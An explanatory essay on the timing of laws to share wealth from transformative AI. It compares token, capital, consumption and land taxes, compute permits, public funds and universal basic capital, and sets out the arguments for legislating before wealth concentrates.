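# Laws for sharing AI-generated wealth: whether they must be passed before transformative AI or can follow it

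## What these laws are and why their value can rise over time

Laws for sharing AI-generated wealth ("sharing laws") create taxes, public ownership stakes and benefit-sharing rules meant to spread the gains from artificial intelligence beyond the people who own it. A legislature can pass a sharing law before AI has produced very large gains (an early law) or afterwards (a late law). A late law applies to far more wealth, but the government has to collect it from companies and owners who have grown much richer and may be able to refuse.

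The choice matters most if AI becomes transformative, meaning that it can do nearly all economically valuable work and changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the comparison with the industrial revolution in 2016. The part about work follows *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, which includes physical work done by robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), uses a stricter definition that requires machines to do every such task better than people. AI is not yet transformative under any of these definitions.

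### Who earns what

A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages and benefits, and partly to owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. These parts are called the labour share and the capital share.

Economists who expect transformative AI to shrink the labour share argue that wages depend on whether some essential tasks still need a person. As long as some do, people move into those tasks, and their pay holds up because their work is scarce while everything else gets cheaper. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, no employer has to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job, and that cost keeps falling. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, the labour share then tends towards zero, and income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. Korinek and Lockwood think a large fall in the labour share is likely enough to plan for but not certain, because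 people may still want some goods and services from other people.

A falling labour share mostly moves income from many people to few, because capital is owned so unequally. Growiec and colleagues point out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite American Gini coefficients, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold about 2%, according to Federal Reserve survey data in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

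It also shifts away from the main tax base. A tax base is the income, wealth or activity that a government taxes, and rich countries rely mainly on labour income. Korinek and Lockwood worry that this base could erode just when more people need support.

### Three families of sharing law

Taxes are the most familiar of these laws. A token tax, for example, would add a small charge for each token, the small unit of text or data that an AI model processes, and the AI company would pass the money on to the treasury. AI companies already bill by the token. Most of the revenue of Anthropic, one of the two leading American AI companies, comes from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Governments could instead tax profits, robots or compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). They could also impose a capital levy, a one-time tax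 on existing wealth. The capital levy is a special case for timing because it can reach gains that owners made before the law passed.

A government that raises money this way must also decide how to spend it. The best-known option is a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. How much this narrows the gap between rich and poor depends on who pays for it, so Growiec and colleagues assess the payment together with the tax that funds it.

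Public stakes give citizens a share of the assets themselves. A sovereign wealth fund, for example, is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to public spending or to citizens. It could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a yearly dividend. Under the broader idea of universal basic capital, every citizen has a share of productive assets, held by them or on their behalf, and receives a return on it. In one design that Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms would have to transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everybody. Citizens could not sell these, because if some sold and others bought, ownership would concentrate again. Economists call this approach predistribution because it spreads ownership before anyone earns the income, whereas a tax redistributes the income afterwards.

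Benefit-sharing rules oblige a company to hand over part of its gains on stated terms. For example, a rule might require any AI company that earns more than $500 billion in a year to pay a fifth of the excess into a fund for the public. The $500 billion threshold is a trigger, a measurable condition that brings an already agreed rule into effect. Korinek and Lockwood list a voluntary version, the windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional returns. A legislature could make the same terms compulsory, but the rule would then look much like a tax with a very high threshold, so there is no sharp line between benefit-sharing rules and taxes.

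### Why waiting costs a sharing law less than a safety law

A law might require developers to test new models before release to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Its value would lie in preventing a disaster. If a developer releases an untested model and someone uses it to start an epidemic, a testing law passed the following year may prevent the next epidemic, but it can't undo the deaths from the first.

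Delay matters less for laws that share wealth. If a company makes an enormous profit that no government taxes, most of that profit still exists a year later as cash, shares, buildings and chips. A legislature can tax it then with a capital levy, or leave it alone and tax next year's profit, which may be larger. Families who lost their wages still go without in the meantime, and owners may spend some of the money or move it abroad. But the wealth available to tax keeps growing during the delay.

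A simple formula separates the growth from the risk:

**expected yield = probability that the government can enforce the law × rate × tax base**

"Expected" here means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. For a public stake, the rate is the fraction of the company the public holds, and the base is the company's profits.

In an invented example, an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. AI then triples output, and workers' share falls from 60% to 20%.

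| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 240 |
| Revenue from labour tax (25%) | 15 | 15 |
| Revenue from capital tax (15%) | 6 | 36 |
| Revenue from one extra point of capital tax | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Chance of enforcing that extra point | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected yield of that extra point | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Workers as a group earn what they earned before, but the economy is three times the size. If the government can still collect all the tax it is owed, total revenue rises from 21 to 51. As a share of output, however, revenue falls from 21% to 17%, because a larger share of income is now lightly taxed.

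The dispute over timing depends on the last rows of the table. Raising the capital tax from 15% to 16% brings in six times as much after the change, since capital income has grown sixfold. The extra point is therefore worth more after the change as long as the chance of enforcing it stays above 0.15, a sixth of its old level of 0.9. The table assumes a chance of 0.1, so the point was worth more in the old economy. At 0.2, it would be worth 0.48 in the new economy, which is more than it was worth in the old one. Two people who agree about everything else, including how rich AI will make the economy, can disagree about timing because one thinks governments will still be able to tax the owners of AI and the other doubts it.

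The table compares collecting at two moments, which is a little different from legislating at two moments. A tax passed early doesn't expire when the gains arrive. The government collects it from the smaller base at first, and later collects whatever it can still enforce. The value of passing the tax early therefore depends a good deal on whether an old law is easier to enforce against powerful owners than a new one. Suppose early passage raised the chance of collecting later from 0.1 to 0.3. The extra point would then yield 0.72 a year in the new economy instead of 0.24. That additional 0.48 a year would come on top of the 0.36 a year that the point could be expected to bring in before the change. If early passage didn't affect the chance of collecting later, the early law would gain only the receipts from the years before the change.

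The formula also treats the base as fixed, but a high enough rate can discourage investment that would have enlarged it. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need in order to invest, from economic rents, which are any return above that. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment the way taxing the normal return does, but in practice governments find it hard to tell a rent from a fair reward for taking a risk.

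### Three dates that people confuse

A legislature passes a law on one date, the law takes effect on another, and the gains from AI arrive on a third. Arguments about whether it is "too early" or "too late" to legislate often confuse these dates.

If a legislature passes a token tax in 2027 that takes effect in 2028, and the large gains come in 2035, the treasury first gets seven years of modest receipts. A profit-sharing rule passed in 2027, with a trigger that no company meets until 2035, collects nothing for eight years and then a great deal. Both are early laws, but only the token tax burdens the industry while it is still growing. A capital levy first passed in 2037 is a late law, but it could still reach fortunes made in 2035.

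The objection that taxing AI now would slow investment is about when a law takes effect, so it is much weaker against a law that passes now but takes effect later. People who fear that AI companies will soon be too powerful to regulate are worried about when the law passes, and may not mind if it collects nothing for a decade.

The date the gains arrive is the hardest to determine, because gains show up in different places at different times. Investors can bid up a company's value years before it makes a profit.

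### Where things stood in late 2026

The labour share in the United States was at a record low in 2026 on two measures. For businesses outside farming, it was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that this series starts in 1947 and stood at 63.9% in early 2000. The other measure divides all employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total that everyone in the economy earns. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them isn't a fall from one quarter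 to the next. A smaller share also doesn't have to mean lower pay, since profits have grown faster than pay.

It is unclear how much of this decline AI has caused. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that the decline began in 2001, long before current AI, and had been particularly steep over the past year. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. According to EconoTimes, Barr's possible causes were technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer dominant firms, and weaker bargaining power. He also saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

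The AI companies, meanwhile, had fast-growing revenue but very little profit to tax. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenue figures are only roughly comparable. Combined and annualized, they equal about a third of one percent of American GDP. Chip makers and cloud companies earn money from AI too, but on this evidence the economy was still well short of a transformation,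 and a sharing law passed in 2026 would have been an early one.

These accounts also show how much depends on whether a law claims a share of profit, revenue or ownership. A tax on Anthropic's third-quarter profit would have raised nothing, while a 1% charge on its revenue would have raised about $170 million, or about fifty cents per American. A public stake in the company would have gained value throughout. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter, $23.3 billion, came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. Nolan ties that charge to the notes' rising value, which means that much of the reported loss was a gain for the noteholders.

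There are three competing views on what legislatures should do. The first is that they should pass sharing laws early, before wealth becomes more concentrated. The second is that they should wait until the gains appear and then tax them. The third is that governments and companies should commit now to terms that apply only if the gains turn out to be large.

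## Which taxes and ownership stakes still yield money when machines do most work

A sharing law gains value over time only if the income it taxes, or the asset it places under public ownership, grows with the economy. Wage taxes don't meet this condition if wages shrink to a very small share of national income. Taxes on hardware or AI software might, depending on which stays scarce. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware owners to end up with nearly all income. In a simulation from the same year, software owners earn the lasting profits instead, and the policy advice based on it differs accordingly.

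### Machines, people and software

Growiec and colleagues start from a production function, a formula that relates a country's output to its inputs:

**Y = F(K, G(H, AI))**

Y is output. K is physical capital, which includes all machines that do something physical, such as lorries, chips and robots. H is human thinking, and AI is software that does similar work. The inner function G combines H and AI into a total, S, and the outer function F combines S with K to produce Y.

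Machines and thinking are complements, which means more of one makes the other more valuable. A lorry needs a driver, human or not, and a driver without a lorry delivers nothing. People and AI may be complements or substitutes. If AI can draft a building's plans but an architect has to check them, cheaper drafts mean more checking, and the architect's time becomes more valuable. If AI can do the checking too, AI and the architect are substitutes, and the architect can charge no more than the software costs to run.

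In the version that Growiec and colleagues use as an example, S depends on a weight β and an exponent ω (omega):

**S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)**

People and AI are complements when ω is negative, substitutes when it is between 0 and 1, and interchangeable when it is exactly 1. The formula for output has the same form, with K and S as the inputs, a weight α and an exponent θ (theta). θ is always negative because machines and thinking remain complements. Each input earns roughly what it contributes to output.

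A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the sign of ω. Suppose β is one half and the economy starts with 100 units each of human and AI thinking, so that each earns half of the total pay for thinking. AI thinking then grows a hundredfold. If ω is −1, total thinking only doubles, because human thinking is now the bottleneck, and people's share of the pay rises to 99%. If ω is 1, total thinking rises fiftyfold and people's share falls to 1%.

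### Why the income moves to hardware

If AI remains a tool that people use, ω stays negative. The owners of AI software do well for a while, but as software becomes plentiful relative to people's time, its share of income tends to zero. Labour and capital end up with stable shares of income, and inequality drifts back towards its level before AI.

Partial automation leads to the same split between labour and capital, but more slowly. Output grows much more than when AI is only a tool, and the high earnings from software may last longer. Eventually, the scarcity of work that only people can do protects the labour share, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

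Full automation makes people and AI substitutes in every essential task. The labour share then tends to zero, as in the example with ω at 1. It would be natural to expect the owners of the software to collect what workers lose, but in this model they don't. The formulas for the shares explain why:

**capital share = α(K/Y)^θ**

**share of all thinking, human and AI = (1 − α)(S/Y)^θ**

Because θ is negative, an input that grows faster than output earns a shrinking share. A company can copy a program onto every available chip almost at once, but somebody has to manufacture the chips. Suppose α is one half, θ is −1, and the economy has 100 units each of machines and thinking. Output is 100, and the owners of machines receive half. If thinking increases tenfold while machines stay the same, output rises to 182 and the machines' share to 91%. After another tenfold increase, output is 198 and the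 machines' share is 99%, which leaves about 2 for the owners of the software, who earned up to 50 at the start.

In the limit, the capital share of income tends to 1, while the shares of labour and AI software tend to 0. But software's share could first rise sharply, before chips and robots run short. How far it rises depends on how much of the machinery built for human operators AI can also run.

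The limit also depends on software continuing to outgrow hardware, as it would if programs kept improving faster than factories could make chips. If hardware and software both grow tenfold, their shares stay the same. Growiec and colleagues list as a baseline assumption that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that would leave software with a constant share instead of the zero share in their conclusion.

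### Taxing capital, and selling permits to build it

When almost all income goes to capital, a capital tax covers almost the whole economy. If the government pays out the proceeds equally, the variance of incomes in a fully automated economy is proportional to (1 − τ)², where τ is the tax rate. A 50% tax therefore cuts the variance to a quarter, which halves the typical gap between people's incomes. Under partial automation, the tax still reduces inequality, but much of the gap comes from wages, which it doesn't tax.

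Compute taxes and robot taxes are capital taxes on particular machines. In this model they are well targeted, since chips and robots are the scarce inputs. Growiec and colleagues worry more about collecting them, because owners can shift profits to tax havens or misstate the value of their capital.

Governments could instead charge for hardware before anyone builds it. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes such a scheme in its "Plan A", which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, cap the growth of robots and compute, and auction tradable permits. The revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

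*Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's commentary on the scenario, quotes an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032 and a permit price of around $200,000 per robot. If the government sold every permit at that price, it would raise about $16 trillion, roughly half of today's American GDP. The commentator expects the cap to slow growth significantly and thinks the permit price looks too low given the scenario's other assumptions.

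Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as a capital tax combined with a basic income that rises with permit revenue. Ownership stays concentrated, as it does under an ordinary capital tax, but evasion is harder because companies pay before they build. The cap also makes hardware scarce by law. Permits could therefore raise money even if chips and robots would otherwise become so cheap and plentiful that nobody earned much from owning them.

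### Giving people income or giving them capital

A universal basic income does not by itself narrow the absolute gap between incomes. If one person earns $200,000 and another $20,000, giving each of them $10,000 leaves them $180,000 apart, although the ratio of their incomes falls from 10 to 7 and the Gini coefficient improves somewhat. Most of the reduction in inequality comes from the tax that funds the payments. A capital tax narrows the gap because it takes more from people who own more. Growiec and colleagues find that the same tax would narrow the gap less if the revenue were used to subsidise wages, and would widen it if the revenue were used to subsidise AI.

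The payment also has to grow. A basic income of $12,000 a year is a fifth of an average income of $60,000, but if average income rises tenfold and the payment stays the same, it falls to a fiftieth. Growiec and colleagues recommend indexing the payment to capital income, the fastest-growing part of the economy, and they expect capital owners to lobby for a slower index. If an early law creates a basic income without the right index, the payment could be worth little relative to average income by the time people depend on it.

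Universal basic capital avoids the indexing problem, because someone who owns a thousandth of a company receives a thousandth of its dividends, however large they become. A 100% capital tax paid out equally would give people the same incomes as an equal division of all capital. But under the tax, the owners would still control their assets and have a strong incentive to hide them or move them abroad. Growiec and colleagues therefore guess that incentives would be better under universal basic capital, though they call this speculation.

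Control also separates the proposals that Trammell and Ho (2026) classify in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Under a basic income, citizens influence capital only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital can give those rights to citizens directly. Trammell and Ho push the idea to its limit with a "kill switch", a device that would let each citizen shut down a piece of valuable equipment, much as workers stop production by striking.

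The case for control is that cash payments depend on the state continuing to pay, and companies continuing to obey it, long after people's labour has lost its value. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be overstated. Rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly, and could in principle do so indefinitely.

People who want citizens to own capital could still favour giving them cash, because recipients can buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho reply that many would save too little or invest badly, having grown up in a world where they could live off their work. Broad ownership may also protect people other than the owners, if concentrated wealth would otherwise give a few people undue political power. Unlike small savers, a large public fund can also buy into private companies and coordinate how it votes its shares.

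Korinek and Lockwood also argue that public shares in AI companies work as insurance, even for a government that has no idea whether AI will transform the economy or disappoint. If AI transforms the economy, the shares are likely to pay well just as revenue from labour taxes falls. If it disappoints, the shares pay little, but the government can still tax wages.

### Land and energy

Unlike chips, land can't be moved, and nobody can make more of it. A tax on the value of unimproved land therefore takes money from the owner without reducing the amount of land. Data centres and factories need sites, so land could become more valuable as AI spreads. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths and perhaps unique datasets. They warn that the supply of some of these only looks fixed, since a high enough price for rare earths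 would lead companies to find more.

The present tax base is small. Research cited by Growiec and colleagues finds that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share has historically been rather flat. The value of a site is also hard to separate from the value of what stands on it. The production function above omits land and energy, so the model gives no direct result for these taxes. Growiec and colleagues expect them to behave like a capital tax in the long run, because chips and robots need both land and energy.

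Energy is easier to tax because utilities already meter it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They point out that it is much harder to tell which electricity goes to AI. A search engine, for example, uses power to answer queries, and the answers may later help to train a model. Companies can also move computation to places with lower taxes. If the tax is meant to raise revenue, efficiency is another problem, because better chips and algorithms let a company do the same work with less electricity.

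### Consumption taxes first, capital taxes later

Korinek and Lockwood give more weight than Growiec and colleagues to the harm that taxes can do, and they arrive at a sequence: tax consumption while labour declines, and make capital taxes the main source only later. They start from a ceiling on what labour taxes can raise. Raising the rate eventually loses money because people work less, and the most a government can collect, as a share of output, is:

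**labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)**

Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and 5% when it is 5%. American taxes of all kinds currently raise about 25% of GDP, so on these numbers labour taxes alone couldn't fund the present American government once the labour share fell to 20%.

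A consumption tax has a wider base because people spend money from every source. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people hold at the start. For example, a 25% sales tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on both. Either way, a person with $100 pays $20 in tax and buys $80 of goods.

The one-time part of that equivalence makes a consumption tax attractive in an economy where most inequality comes from wealth. It taxes existing fortunes when their owners spend them, without changing the reward for saving. A tax on investment returns reduces that reward. If $100 earns 5% a year for 30 years, it grows to $432. A 40% tax on the returns cuts the growth rate to 3%, so the saver ends up with $243, which is 44% less. Over a longer period, the percentage lost would be even larger. Under a 25% consumption tax,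 the saver can buy 20% less whether they spend the money now or in 30 years, so the tax gives them no reason to spend it sooner.

Korinek and Lockwood rank these taxes differently from Growiec and colleagues. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax, because it falls on wages and profits alike. But they assume that households keep saving enough to sustain growth, so their capital tax reduces inequality without slowing the construction of machines. Korinek and Lockwood account for the investment lost to a capital tax. They add a tax on the normal return to capital only to supplement consumption taxes, when evasion, administrative costs or a shift to untaxed activities at home limit how high those taxes can go.

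A consumption tax, even one passed late, could reach gains made years earlier, provided that the owners eventually spend the money on goods the government can tax. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected increase in such a tax works partly as a capital levy, because it reduces what existing wealth can buy.

Consumption taxes might raise much less money when machines do most work. People in the United States consume about two-thirds of income, so a 30% consumption tax would raise about 20% of income. If a few owners with more money than they can spend reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems came to hold the wealth, consumption might fall to a tenth of income, and the same tax would raise 3%. At that point, Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital directly, including the normal return.

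They compare choosing a rate to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual rate on AI-run capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. The best rate is higher if capital grows very fast and people are less willing to wait for consumption, reaching about 11% in one of their examples. Both rates are far below those that Growiec and colleagues find would be needed to reduce inequality substantially, but they apply each year to the capital itself, not just to the income from it.

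### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for token taxes as a surcharge at the point of sale. Governments could enforce the tax through the systems they use to track compute, and would collect it where people use the AI, regardless of where the servers are. Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax while governments rely mainly on consumption taxes, but only on sales to final consumers. If a bakery paid the tax on the AI that plans its deliveries, the tax would raise the price of bread and discourage the bakery from using AI to cut its costs.

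Growiec and colleagues rate the token tax as the least effective instrument they examine. It could do well at first, even better than a capital tax, because ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. But in all their scenarios software's share of income eventually tends to zero, so the tax would end up raising almost nothing relative to the size of the economy. If they are right, delaying a token tax would lose revenue in a way that delaying a capital tax would not. Most of the money would come while software is still scarce, and a legislature that waited for full automation could miss it.

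### If AI companies keep their monopoly profits

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about software. The simulation follows 2,000 households, companies, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods, and tracks every payment so that no money appears or vanishes. Half of the economy combines routine workers with robots, and the other half combines cognitive workers with AI compute. The owner of the AI model charges a markup that takes a quarter of the value produced in the cognitive half, or about 13% of total output. This profit, which Wossnig calls the AI rent, lasts for the whole simulation.

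A 10% levy on AI value, which resembles a tax on AI revenue, raises 3.7% of output. A 15% tax on income from robots raises 1.5%, and ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing. Wossnig therefore recommends the levy as the main measure, with the robot tax as a complement.

The difference from Growiec and colleagues comes mostly from which input is scarce in each model. Wossnig assumes that anyone can rent similar chips, so competition drives the profit on them towards zero. AI compute also loses 18% of its value every year, and its owners need their gross income to replace it. The trained model and its brand are scarce because rivals can't easily copy them. In Growiec and colleagues' production function, software is abundant and hardware limits output. They don't model monopoly, and assume only that each input is paid roughly according to what it contributes. A lasting markup on software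 would break that assumption.

How much a tax raises also depends on where the AI's owners are. In Wossnig's main simulation, a foreign company owns the AI, and the rent leaves the country as a tax-deductible licence fee that corporate tax can't capture. In a second version with domestic owners, ordinary taxes on capital and wealth do capture the rent. The digital levy's advantage over the alternatives is therefore smaller for the United States than for a country that imports its AI.

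Both models assume which input will be scarce rather than establishing it. Wossnig describes the rent as calibrated, not estimated, and bases its size on studies of markups in the wider economy. Those studies found that American companies' prices rose from about 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% by 2016, though economists dispute the size of that increase. The leading AI developers run at a loss, as Wossnig acknowledges, and don't expect to be consistently profitable until about 2029 or 2030. Competition from models that anyone can download could prevent those profits altogether. When Wossnig simulates strong competition, the rent disappears and the levy raises little.

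The rent could also be larger than 13% of output. In the simulation, it reaches about a quarter if the AI owner's pricing power grows as the economy comes to depend on its model, and approaches half if AI companies also take over a growing part of production. Adding a similar markup for the software inside robots roughly doubles the original 13%. The levy remains effective in these cases, while the robot tax still misses most of the profit because it falls on the hardware.

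In Wossnig's model, taxing the rent reduces output by about a fifth in the long run if AI companies can respond by supplying less. Revenue keeps rising with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate tested, but the model caps the damage in each period, so this result doesn't rule out a point beyond which higher rates would bring in less.

The levy on AI value is a percentage of revenue, which avoids two problems with a charge per token. Wossnig reports the objections of the commentator Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens and could change it to produce fewer of them. Prices per token have also been falling by a factor of about 200 a year, and a charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but 2,000% to a price of five cents.

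A legislature that doesn't know which input will stay scarce can choose a tax base that covers both. A tax on profits above the normal return would fall on chip owners if chips stay scarce and on AI developers if they keep a monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood favour high tax rates on these profits where governments can identify them. A public fund that owns shares across the whole economy would also cover both cases. A fund that owns only AI developers is riskier because, if Growiec and colleagues are right, the developers could lose most of their share of income to the companies that own the chips and robots.

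| Instrument | While some essential tasks need people | Once machines can do them all | Main threat to the yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income tax | Main source of revenue | Tends to zero as a share of output | Falling labour share |
| Consumption tax | Broad base, little harm to investment | Strong while people buy most of what the economy produces | Owners reinvest instead of spending |
| Capital, compute or robot tax | Useful, but discourages investment | Base approaches all income if hardware is scarce | Competition removes profits on hardware |
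| Permits for compute and robots | Can raise money wherever the cap binds | Large revenue under a binding cap | Governments fail to enforce the cap |
| Land or energy tax | Small base | Grows if land or power becomes a bottleneck | More efficient chips and algorithms |
| Token tax or levy on AI revenue | Useful while software earns high profits | Fades if software is abundant, strong if monopoly profits last | Competition between AI companies |
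| Universal basic capital | Narrows inequality in ownership | Grows with the capital stock | Citizens sell their shares, or hold the wrong companies |

### Paying citizens now or building a public fund

The government can pay out the revenue or invest it. Wossnig compares two policies that raise similar amounts. A 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country raises about 4% of output, which goes directly to residents in equal payments. The 10% digital levy raises 3.7%, which the state keeps.

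| | Wealth Gini | Government's net worth, in years of output |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI rent | 0.544 | 0.9 |
| Equal payments to citizens | 0.506 | 0.9 |
| Levy kept by the state | 0.535 | 2.8 |

The payments reduce wealth inequality about four times as much as the retained levy does, although both effects are modest. The payments leave the state no richer than if it had collected nothing. The retained levy triples the government's net worth and gives it a stake in the automated economy, but families who lose their wages in the meantime receive less of the money.

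Wossnig considers the choice political because it depends on whether households or the state should hold the claim on the automated economy. In the simulation, the case for the public fund is slightly stronger if the AI rent keeps growing, because the AI's owners then use their profits to buy up the rest of the economy faster, and a government that has paid out all its revenue has no stake of its own.

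## The case for legislating before wealth concentrates

People who want early sharing laws fear that AI will make a small group of owners rich enough to block or evade any later law. Huang and Manning (2025), in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, give a full version of the argument. Saffron Huang is a researcher at Anthropic and co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on democratic control of new technologies. Sam Manning is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their reasoning has four steps:

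1. Transformative AI may concentrate wealth more than any earlier technology.
2. Very rich people can use their wealth to shape tax law.
3. A sharing law therefore becomes harder to pass and enforce as the need for it grows.
4. So governments should spread ownership before the wealth concentrates.

### Why a late law might fail

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the fortunes AI might create with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of American GDP, which would be around $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chip makers and the businesses that build on them taking in a combined $3 trillion a year. Investors might then value them at $30 trillion, and some of their owners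 would have trillions each.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe ways wealth and power could concentrate besides the shift of income from wages to capital. The first company or country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in general, might gain a lead that nobody can close. A government with automated police and surveillance might no longer need public support. They claim that extreme concentration is more likely with advanced AI than without it, but they don't predict any of these outcomes.

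Huang and Manning support the second step with examples, such as the Medici and the American robber barons, but don't try to measure how much influence money buys. They put more weight on everyone else's loss of bargaining power. Employers compromise with workers partly because they need them, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes. If AI did most of the work, both reasons would weaken. Ordinary people would then lose power even if a billion dollars bought no more influence than it does today.

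Huang and Manning fear that politicians won't create a large basic income until the labour market collapses. By then, the people who need the payments may have little power to demand an adequate amount or to prevent later cuts.

Some of the best evidence against this step comes from Huang and Manning's own essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, *Predistribution over Redistribution*. In the 1970s, the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of almost 2% of American GDP, and the government later broke it up. The British East India Company had private armies and ruled large parts of India until the Crown took over. Huang and Manning conclude that governments would probably break up, regulate or nationalise an AI company before its profits reached 1% of world output. If that's right, a company can become enormously rich without becoming too powerful to tax. But both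 companies depended on large numbers of people, who could strike, quit or change sides. A company that ran on AI and robots would depend on far fewer, so these precedents may not apply.

Economic growth could also make owners less determined to resist sharing, because a given payment to each person would take a smaller share of output. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. An owner who would fight a 50% tax might accept a 5% one. In a world that rich, they argue, the size of the share matters much less than making sure it isn't zero. Supporters of early laws can use this point too, because even a small guaranteed share, which is easier to pass today, could eventually be worth a great deal.

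### Why spread ownership instead of passing an early tax

The first three steps support legislating early, but an early tax would satisfy them. Huang and Manning want ownership because a tax leaves the concentrated wealth in place, along with whatever influence it buys. Even under the equally shared capital tax that Growiec and colleagues model, the same people would still own the capital and could lobby every year for a lower rate.

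Huang and Manning take the underlying ideal from the philosopher John Rawls: a "property-owning democracy", in which citizens start with capital and skills of their own. Welfare-state capitalism, by contrast, tops up low incomes but leaves most wealth with a few people. Rawls thought a property-owning democracy was more just because it also spreads political influence.

Huang and Manning suggest that a trucking company could give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and that the drivers it replaces could receive some of the shares. AI companies could also contribute shares, according to how much publicly funded research they use. Governments could give every citizen an allowance of compute, and pay for electricity, internet access and AI training where people lack them. As a precedent, Huang and Manning cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans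 access to education, housing and business loans.

The training proposals don't fit transformative AI well. Education under the GI Bill raised veterans' pay because employers needed educated people. If machines can do nearly all the work, a course in using AI won't restore wages. Huang and Manning reply that people who no longer work could still own AI and delegate work to it, but for that they would need assets rather than training. The GI Bill is a better precedent for partial automation, where human skills keep their value.

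Some ways of spreading ownership must begin while people still have jobs. In *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Gardels recommends copying Australia's retirement system, which began in 1991. Employers and employees pay part of each wage into investment funds, whose assets are now worth more than the country's annual GDP. A government can't start such a scheme after wages have disappeared. The funds also need a long time to grow, so they would help much less if the large gains from AI arrived within ten years.

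Huang and Manning accept that governments may need redistribution as well. They also acknowledge drawbacks. For example, growth might slow for a while if tax incentives led AI companies to build cheap assistants for the public before tools for large firms.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for collaborating early because nobody yet knows who will benefit most from superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). This argument doesn't depend on owners corrupting anyone. In the book, Bostrom proposes a "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

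One argument for legislating early is that people will agree to share wealth from AI while nobody knows who will get it. Homeowners will likewise pay into a common insurance fund while nobody knows whose house will burn down, but it's too late to set up the fund after the fire. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so they should prefer a secure, moderate share to a small chance of an enormous one.

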